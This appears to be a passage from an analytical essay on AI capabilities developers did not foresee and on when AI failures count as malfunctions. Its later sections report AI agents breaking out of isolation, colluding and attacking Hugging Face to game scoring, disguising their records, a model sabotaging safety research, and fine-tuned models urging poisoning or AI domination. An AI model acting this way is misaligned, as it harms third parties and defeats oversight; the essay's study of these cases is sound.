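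Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If you ask for 47 × 36 directly, the model has to get the first digit of 1,692 right immediately. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easy, and the results become part of the text it reads before writing the next token.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the technique systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed models a few solved problems followed by a new one, and varied whether the solved problems included the reasoning or only the answers. Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM solved 17.9 percent of a set of grade-school word problems when shown only the answers and about 58 percent when shown the reasoning too, with the same weights both times. Other researchers soon found that they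 could replace the solved problems with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

The technique helped on tasks where scores had barely risen as models grew. Anyone extrapolating from earlier scores would have accurately predicted how a large model performed with ordinary prompts, but badly underestimated what it could do with the technique.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the one by Wei, Wang and colleagues. He takes the delay as a sign that companies may be unable to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before releasing it. If Gwern is right, customers found the trick after closer to two months, and most of the 19 months passed between that discovery and the paper. But Matuschak's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because the customers already had the model when they found the trick.

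This was a new way of using a model, but it is mainly an example of a discovery that outsiders made first. OpenAI had GPT-3 before anyone else, but its customers worked out how to get arithmetic from it, which makes these players designers in Houkes and Vermaas's terms.

GPT-3 couldn't multiply well when people asked for the answer directly, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily been wrong about it. But it would have been a mistake to leave out that condition and say that GPT-3 couldn't multiply.

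### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that developers can't predict some abilities simply by extrapolating smaller models' scores. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion weights, and then did much better.

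In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many such jumps come from how researchers score models' answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right (*p*) | Penalty per token (−ln *p*) | Chance of getting all ten right (*p*¹⁰) |
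|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

If these rows were five models of increasing size, the first column would look like steady progress. In the last column, the first two models would seem unable to do the task, and the third would suddenly succeed about a third of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more general version, in which a hidden score *z* rises smoothly with a model's scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the benchmark counts a success only when *z* passes a threshold.

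Schaeffer and colleagues examined claims of emergence on a large collection of language tasks. Over 92 percent of the claims involved just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also produced jumps in the measured performance of image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Other researchers then looked for sudden improvements that persist when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints saved during training, using two multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike accuracy, the last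 two measures have no threshold for counting an answer as correct. All three still began to improve only when the model's average loss, the penalty that training reduces, fell below a certain level.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a cleaner counterexample, a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. No choice of metric can remove this kind of jump. But the problem was specially constructed, so it shows that real jumps are possible, not how common they are among the skills people care about.

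The dispute has continued since then, partly over how to define emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes emergence as abrupt and hard to foresee, but asks whether an ability should still count if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test and rises smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. For example, getting nine digits of a ten-digit account number right still sends the money to the wrong place. The same paper quotes a different explanation by Lu and colleagues, that supposedly emergent abilities result from memory, knowledge of language, and learning from the examples in a prompt.

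Newer evidence also suggests that some jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary and word length. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

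*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging each claim separately, by checking whether the jump still appears with other metrics and prompts and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. This seems right. Many of the famous jumps probably resulted from how the models were scored, but some probably didn't, and it's hard to tell in advance which kind a new ability will be.

Schaeffer's reply is partly reassuring for developers. A company that had measured the first two rows of the table could have used the trend in the first column to roughly predict the results in the last row. But the company would have needed to be testing that task already, so a better metric doesn't help developers anticipate capabilities on tasks nobody has thought of.

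### Predictions from smaller models

Developers can predict some things about a model impressively well. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it predicted the model's final loss on a body of computer code that wasn't in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted this curve to them:

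*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that more computing power won't remove. GPT-4's actual loss was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also successfully predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each with tests that the solution must pass. The company based its prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It found that, on average, the negative logarithm of a model's pass rate fell smoothly as computing power increased.

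Pass rates near zero are hard to estimate, so OpenAI applied the method only to problems that each of the smaller models had solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI could therefore predict how much a skill would improve after the small models had shown some trace of it, but not whether a skill that none of them had shown would appear.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

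Researchers have since tried to forecast a wider range of skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes several approaches. One first predicts a model's loss from its computing power, then its task scores from its loss. Another groups tasks to find those that are predictable. The paper itself tries to predict the best, rather than the average, performance that developers can attain with a given amount of computing power. It acknowledges that forecasts of task scores have been much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

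The two-step method can fail if Du and colleagues are right about thresholds. Suppose an ability appears only when the loss falls below 2.2, and every model a company has measured is above 2.3. Their scores will all be near chance, so a line fitted to them will be flat. The company could correctly predict that its next model will have a loss of 2.1 and still wrongly predict that it won't have the ability.

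### Why average loss doesn't identify tasks

Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one skill may matter for only a tiny part of it. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability the model gives to those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. The model then goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. The loss on each of those tokens falls from about 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.000005. If the average loss is about 2, a forecast that is wrong by 1 percent is off by 0.02, over 4,000 times the size of that drop.

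Two models with the same loss might still differ in ability, with one slightly better at chemistry and the other at rhyming. Post-training can also change what a model does for its users without changing the computing power used for pretraining. And since the loss doesn't depend on the prompts people write later, developers couldn't have used it to predict that GPT-3 would do better with step-by-step prompts.

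OpenAI ran into a related problem when it built GPT-4b micro, a specialized model for protein research, with Retro Biosciences. It could use small versions to predict how larger ones would score on perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and on standard protein benchmarks. But OpenAI writes that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in the real world. OpenAI therefore needed laboratory experiments to find out whether the model was useful.

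### More time to think

In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that late in the project, the team gave the model more time to work on each problem, eventually hours. She said the extra time "gave surprising gains," which the researchers saw only after the evaluations had finished and a colleague had graded the answers. The Decoder reports that Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the result also surprised people inside the company.

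Further training also improved this model, so its success wasn't due to thinking time alone. But the gains Hsu describes are a fairly clear example of an ability that depended on a new way of using a model, and a test that cut the model off after a few minutes would probably have missed them. AI Dungeon players found something similar, though here the developer made the discovery and the model worked for hours rather than writing a few lines.

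### Four thousand mathematics problems

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how its work on the problem began. On September 1, 2026, the company heard rumors that someone had resolved two of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Because of these rumors and a "step change in performance" in an unreleased model, it decided to try the model on all the open prize problems and a few others. By September 5, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had resolved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

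In a less flattering account, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after it received information about his work on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Whoever deserves the credit, OpenAI apparently tried the problem when it did partly because of news from outside the company.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model on 372 mathematics problems. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

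According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI lists 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The model therefore made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6 percent. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 percent had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

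OpenAI doesn't seem to have known beforehand which problems the model would solve, since it also ran the model on about 3,600 others that gave it nothing to publish. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failure cost about as much, the company spent about $360,000 to $3.6 million on the failures.

OpenAI didn't predict these abilities but found them before release. Outsiders couldn't have found them first, because they didn't have the model. A week before the papers came out, a panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI asked AI companies, according to Constantin, to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. Anyone can check a Lean proof with software, but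 only OpenAI can rerun the model to see how often it succeeds.

Developers can also run a model on a problem without learning whether it solved it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an earlier test of an internal model on ten research-level problems and says that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs it published on October 6, and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Where there is no Lean proof, OpenAI may need outside mathematicians to establish what its model has achieved.

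### Protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins. People usually do this with specialized models, such as RFdiffusion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, GPT-6 models can design a new protein's shape and amino acid sequence by reasoning and writing code.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19 percent success rate, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

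A second experiment tested sequences that GPT-6 had redesigned. The model rewrote the three loops that nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, use to attach to their targets. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 (70 percent) attached. GPT-6 also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of the 272 new versions could still attach to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required structure, 43.7 percent of the designs by OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

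It is less clear that this ability surprised OpenAI. The announcement came two months after the first GPT-6 models went on sale, so the ability fits best among those that a developer finds after release, though OpenAI may have discovered it before announcing it. OpenAI had also already worked on protein design with GPT-4b micro, so its researchers may well have expected a general model to manage it eventually.

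OpenAI learned how good the models' protein designs were by having them made and tested. It also partly inferred how the models produce them. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models' written reasoning and code "suggest" that the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. An outsider with the same reasoning and code could draw the same conclusion.

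### Claude Mythos Preview

Skill in computer security can be used to defend systems or break into them, so it matters whether a developer meant its model to have it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws.

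Claw Times, a news site, quotes Anthropic as saying, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The company attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic's statement is about what it trained for, and a company can expect a capability it doesn't train for. Finding flaws involves reading code closely and working out what happens when someone misuses it, so better programmers tend to be better at it. Anthropic could easily have predicted that a better coding model would be better at hacking, without predicting how much better. The word "explicitly" is also consistent with training on ordinary programming tasks, such as fixing bugs, that teach much the same skills.

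Mythos Preview's hacking skill is therefore at most an ability whose extent Anthropic didn't predict before training. Anthropic found it in its own tests and described it publicly, and others, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have tested it too. In the terms that Grzankowski and colleagues used for WD-40, breaking into computers is something Mythos Preview can do but not its function, though this makes no difference to people whose computers it can break into.

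### From surprise to authority

A developer that did not expect its model to have an ability may still know what the model can do now, although repeated surprises may make the developer seem not much of an authority.

When a capability genuinely surprises a model's developer, making the model didn't give the developer knowledge of that capability. By August 31, 2026, OpenAI had already made the choices that produced its mathematics model, and the model was presumably about as capable as it would be five days later. But the company didn't know the model could resolve the Navier–Stokes problem until it had run the model for 88 hours. After that, OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to know what the model could do in mathematics, and epistemic authority requires no more than that.

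For a while, some players of a computer game were probably better placed than OpenAI's engineers to judge whether GPT-3 could multiply. Their advantage couldn't last, because anyone at OpenAI could read about the players' trick and try it. The engineers could then test it on thousands of problems, and they also had the training data.

Surprise is also a poor measure of ignorance, since it depends on what people expected. If two engineers had the same evidence, the one who expected less of a model would be surprised by its capabilities more often. A lack of surprise does not show much knowledge either. Someone at Anthropic who expected Mythos Preview to be good at hacking might have had no idea which systems it could break into.

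Most reports of surprise also come from developers. Calling a result surprising is good publicity, and a company with a dangerous product has an obvious reason to say it didn't train the product to be dangerous. These reports may be true, but the step-by-step case is more convincing because the people who reported it weren't announcing their own product.

Past surprises undermine the common argument that a model can't do something because nobody designed it to. GPT-3, for example, could do some multiplication without being designed for it. If a company has instead spent weeks trying to get its model to do something, with step-by-step prompts and hours of thinking time, past surprises are only a reason to ask what the company might have missed.

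## Failures that developers did not anticipate, and whether they are malfunctions

Some failures surprise developers as much as new abilities do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT and found within days that the new version flattered people. The company agreed that something had gone wrong. But the flattery was a malfunction only if the model was supposed to do something else, and theories of function differ on what a trained model is supposed to do.

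### Malfunctions, misuse and design faults

An object malfunctions on a particular occasion if four conditions hold:

1. The object has a certain function.
2. Somebody is using it for that function, in the way and under the conditions it is meant for.
3. It doesn't perform the function, or performs it worse than it should.
4. The cause is the state of the object itself, not outside interference.

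Suppose a rung breaks under a 200-pound painter on a ladder rated for 300 pounds. The ladder malfunctioned if he had set it up correctly, but he misused it if he had laid it across a gap as a bridge. The ladder also doesn't keep the rain off him, but that isn't a malfunction, because ladders have no such function.

A design fault is a flaw in the plan for a product, so it can exist before anything goes wrong. A ladder designed with tubing that is too thin has a design fault even while it hangs unused. A well-designed ladder can still malfunction because of one bad weld.

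Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argued in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015) that a program can have unwanted side effects but can't fail at its job the way a worn-out machine does, because it does whatever its design makes it do. Trained models are similar in that every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy flatters people, they all will. When an AI system malfunctions, the cause is nearly always in the design, if "design" includes the training. But nobody chose the weights the way an engineer chooses parts, so there may be no single decision identifiable as the mistake.

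A single wrong output doesn't prove that a system has malfunctioned. If a company says its classifier catches 90 percent of tumors, and a hospital finds that it missed 10 out of 100, the classifier is working as well as the company said. If it missed 25, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The theories of function disagree about harder cases. Suppose a technician runs the classifier on a scan from a machine that isn't on the company's list, and the classifier misses a tumor. On Neander's view, this is a malfunction if the company intended the classifier to find tumors on any scan. Under the ICE theory, it looks like misuse, because the technician departed from the use plan. But if the hospital had tested the classifier on that machine and written its own instructions, the failure would be a malfunction relative to the hospital's plan.

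On the etiological theory, missing this tumor may be no more of a malfunction than a fish's gills failing on land, because training kept the network's settings for how well they worked on scans from other machines. On Cummins's account, nothing has malfunctioned. But if a system's function comes from how it is deployed, the classifier has failed, since the hospital was using it to find tumors.

### False statements by chatbots

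A language model asked to explain how Galileo's lessons about the heavens influenced Aristotle may write a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. AI researchers call such fluent falsehoods hallucinations. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use this example in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* and accept that the best current models are less likely to make the mistake. They also note that, when asked directly for the dates, a model that does make the mistake will often give them correctly.

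Some philosophers deny that these falsehoods are malfunctions. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT generates true and false statements by the same process, which is meant to produce text that sounds right, so a false statement doesn't mean that the process has failed.

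Ackermann and Emanuilov also conclude that hallucination is a "structural outcome" of how transformers are built and trained, not an incidental defect. They say that a transformer must always produce another token, that attention makes each token fit the others, that training rewards resemblance to human text, and that post-training rewards complete answers over hesitant ones.

Their claim that a model has no option to abstain is the weak point, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and developers can train models to produce it. If post-training penalizes hesitation, the developer chose that and can change it. The word "designed" in their title is also misleading, since falsehoods may be only a side effect of the design, like a car's pollution.

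Developers do sometimes choose settings that make errors more likely. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, explain how. For each possible next token *i*, the network computes a score *zᵢ*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*Pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a correct one with a score of 2 and a wrong one with a score of 1. The wrong token has a 12 percent chance of appearing at a temperature of 0.5, a 27 percent chance at 1, and a 38 percent chance at 2. Always choosing the most probable token would minimize such errors, but developers usually let the software pick at random among the more probable ones because the results are more useful. When Fingscheidt and colleagues made a video generator always choose the most probable token, the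 picture froze after one second.

Making a model's output less random can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 which river flows through Braunschweig, Germany (the Oker). With settings that allowed more randomness, the model wrote "Ocker." With stricter settings it named the Oste, a different river. With the strictest it named the Oder, then added that the Oder doesn't flow through Braunschweig. This was one question to one small model, but it suggests that randomness is only part of the cause of such errors.

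Some argue that whether content made up by an AI system is a malfunction depends on what the user expects. Invented dragons may be welcome in a fantasy story, but a user who asks what a river is called wants its real name.

That seems right, and it suggests an answer to the philosophers. If a factory prints a thermometer's scale a centimeter too high, the mercury still expands as it should, but the thermometer gives the wrong temperature. Similarly, a network can calculate flawlessly while the chatbot fails at what people deployed it to do. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI promises to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, which suggests the company doesn't think its product is working properly when it makes things up.

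The theories give these verdicts on a false answer to a factual question:

| What fixes the function | Is the false answer a malfunction? |
|---|---|
| The designer's intention (Neander) | Yes, if the company meant the chatbot to answer truthfully |
| A use plan backed by evidence (ICE) | Yes, if the company had good grounds for thinking it could answer such questions |
| Selection in training (etiological) | Only if training selected for truth, not just for likely or pleasing text |
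| Causal role (Cummins) | No, because nothing in the theory says what the chatbot should do |
| Deployment | Yes, if people deploy or use it to inform |

Under the ICE theory, a company that never tested its chatbot on medical questions isn't justified in saying that answering them is the chatbot's function, so it isn't justified in calling a wrong medical answer a malfunction. This is awkward because a company that tests less has fewer malfunctions to admit. Basing function on deployment avoids the problem, since a company that offers a chatbot for medical questions has given it that function, whether or not the company tested it.

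Several researchers have argued that no language model can avoid false statements entirely. Even if they are right, a false statement can still be a failure, just as a smoke detector that misses a kitchen fire has failed even though no detector catches every fire.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the model had been praising people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern of single-mindedly pursuing human approval.

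OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It says the company had designed ChatGPT's personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful," and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin" but praised the second, which he compared to the reports engineers write after an outage.

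In that second account, OpenAI says the update generally did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. The company released the update because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

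The company's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to cause the problem. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

This was a malfunction by OpenAI's declared standard, since its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. It is less clear that it was one on the etiological theory, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, so a model that flattered them was partly doing what training had rewarded. On Preston's theory, the function of chat assistants might be to keep subscribers, in which case the trial suggested that the update was working well.

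By its own account, OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But it had no test for sycophancy, and it relied on whether users liked the model, a measure that flattery improves.

### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a stranger failure in models they had trained to write insecure code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for code and gets code that hackers could exploit. The examples never mention that the code is unsafe.

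The researchers tested whether a model trained this way could describe its own behavior. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40. The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The researchers then tried harmless questions. The model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

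The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers like these 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. They didn't see it with secure code, and it mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the cause was probably training on insecure code given to someone who hadn't asked for it, rather than on insecure code alone.

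Before publishing, the researchers checked whether others would have predicted this. In a description quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans says they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called this a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. The survey is useful despite its size because, after publication, a number of people said the result had been obvious.

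Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports tips, and got malicious answers 40 percent of the time. OpenAI found that further fine-tuning could reverse the change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods (2026)* reports that, on artificial tasks, misalignment spread more from tasks a model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly.

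More recent work suggests that part of the effect is predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close the original model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was to its activity on the harmful training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how malicious its answers were. Answers were more malicious for questions closer to the training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward.

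This is progress, but the −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions. Their measure also indicates which questions will bring out the misalignment if a dataset causes it, but in 2025 nobody had thought to ask whether insecure code would cause it.

The original result can't fairly be called a malfunction of OpenAI's product, because Betley and colleagues had altered the model. But developers can cause similar failures in their own models by accident. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic, with a setup much closer to the company's real training, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research.

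He also describes an unplanned case. Anthropic had trained some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and its staff did not know about while using them. This was a malfunction relative to both the company's intention and its actual use of the models.

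### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

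The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, although it was trained with only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which let KataGo build a large loop of stones, then surrounded and captured it. This adversary won over 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and 72 percent even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

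Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but they exploit a specific weakness in KataGo. Human experts have learned the loop trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by beginning a small share of its practice games from positions with dangerous loops. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But an adversary they trained further won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from the new attacks, and another adversary then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

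Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. First, they trained KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. A new adversary still won 81 percent of games at a moderate level of search, after training with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. They also replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, which lost to the same kind of attack. They suspect that the problem comes from self-play, in which KataGo learns from games against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it.

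The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, and many of the remaining attacks take a lot of computing power to find. But the developer still could not say which loops were safe, despite knowing about the fault, understanding it well enough to describe it to a beginner, and training against it for over a year.

KataGo's failure against the adversary is a malfunction under most theories. Its developer meant it to play Go well, training rewarded winning, and people use it to find good moves. The adversary makes only legal moves, so nobody is misusing the program. The same training that enabled KataGo to beat amateurs also left it with the fault, so its long record of victories was poor evidence that the fault wasn't there.

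### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves, and gave them fewer safeguards than its products have. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

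Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks, though the people running the test did not know this. The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. The attack did not improve their scores.

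The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Several of OpenAI's assumptions turned out to be wrong. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the isolated environment in which the agents worked. The company had also assumed the tasks were worth attempting, although its models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it has since improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

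One of the investigators had made wrong assumptions too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few separate escapes, no real conversation between agents, and an attempt to steal the answers. She was also wrong about how willing the agents were to disadvantage themselves to help each other, and how hard they would work to disguise their records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

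At least two things failed. The isolated environment malfunctioned because flaws in its software kept it from containing the agents. The agents also malfunctioned by the standard of OpenAI's intentions, since they were supposed to attack only the targets they had been given. But OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. To the extent that cheating earned rewards, the etiological theory counts it as one of the agents' functions.

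### Structural and accidental behavior

Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that some behavior of this general kind isn't a malfunction. His subject is instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for achieving many other goals. He thinks they can arise in two ways, both taken from Aristotle.

One is hypothetical necessity. If you want a bed, it has to be stable and roughly level, even though nothing in the nature of wood requires this. Similarly, if a developer rewards a system for carrying out long plans and then puts it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to succeed, though nobody asked it to. Fourie calls this kind of behavior structural.

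The other is accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither planned the meeting. An AI system's training, its users' requests and the computers it runs on can also combine in ways that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like software bugs.

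Real failures often have both structural and accidental causes. The pressure to cheat in OpenAI's tests was structural, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. But the attack on Hugging Face also depended on a mistaken belief about the scoring and on one agent finding another's messages, and both look like accidents. The structural pressure didn't make cheating inevitable either, since an agent could always stop, and some agents that found the messages refused to take part. With GPT-4o, rewarding approval created a structural pressure toward flattery, but the particular combination of changes that let it through was closer to an accident.

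Such behavior can be a malfunction even though, as Fourie says, it has ordinary causes. A ladder with thin tubing malfunctions when it buckles, even though it buckles by necessity. Fourie allows that an artifact can malfunction relative to its makers' intentions while operating according to its actual structure. He also says that developers, companies and users may impose different ends on one system. A behavior can then be necessary for one of these ends and a failure relative to another. Nobody can rule out every accident, but developers can often fix a particular one, as OpenAI did by withdrawing the update.

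### Whether ignorance is an excuse

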